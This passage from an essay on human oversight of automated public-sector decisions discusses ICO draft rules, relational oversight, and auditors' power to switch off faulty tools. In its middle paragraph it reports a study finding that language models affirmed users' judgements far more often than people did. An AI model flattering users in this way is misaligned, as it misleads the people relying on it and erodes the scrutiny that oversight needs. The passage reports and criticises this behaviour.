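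The British rules only partly fit this approach. Under the ICO's draft, checking a sample of decisions doesn't count as meaningful involvement in the rest. That sensibly protects individuals, but an agency with a limited number of reviewers might prevent more harm by having some of them study patterns. It could do this openly by treating routine decisions as automated, giving people the rights in Article 22C, and using the time saved for audits and appeals.

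Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight also depends on relationships between people. Staff learn about a tool's errors by talking to colleagues, to its developers and to those affected by their decisions. Banks worries that a confident score or a fluent chatbot will make staff less likely to ask a colleague, and cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. The Colorado teams had to discuss each report until they agreed, which gave them some protection against this.

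People who monitor for patterns of error also need the authority to correct them. If an auditor at an unemployment agency finds that a tool is producing false accusations against seasonal workers, cancelling the accusations one by one doesn't fix the tool. Someone must be able to switch it off, return the money and reopen earlier decisions, including those that nobody appealed.
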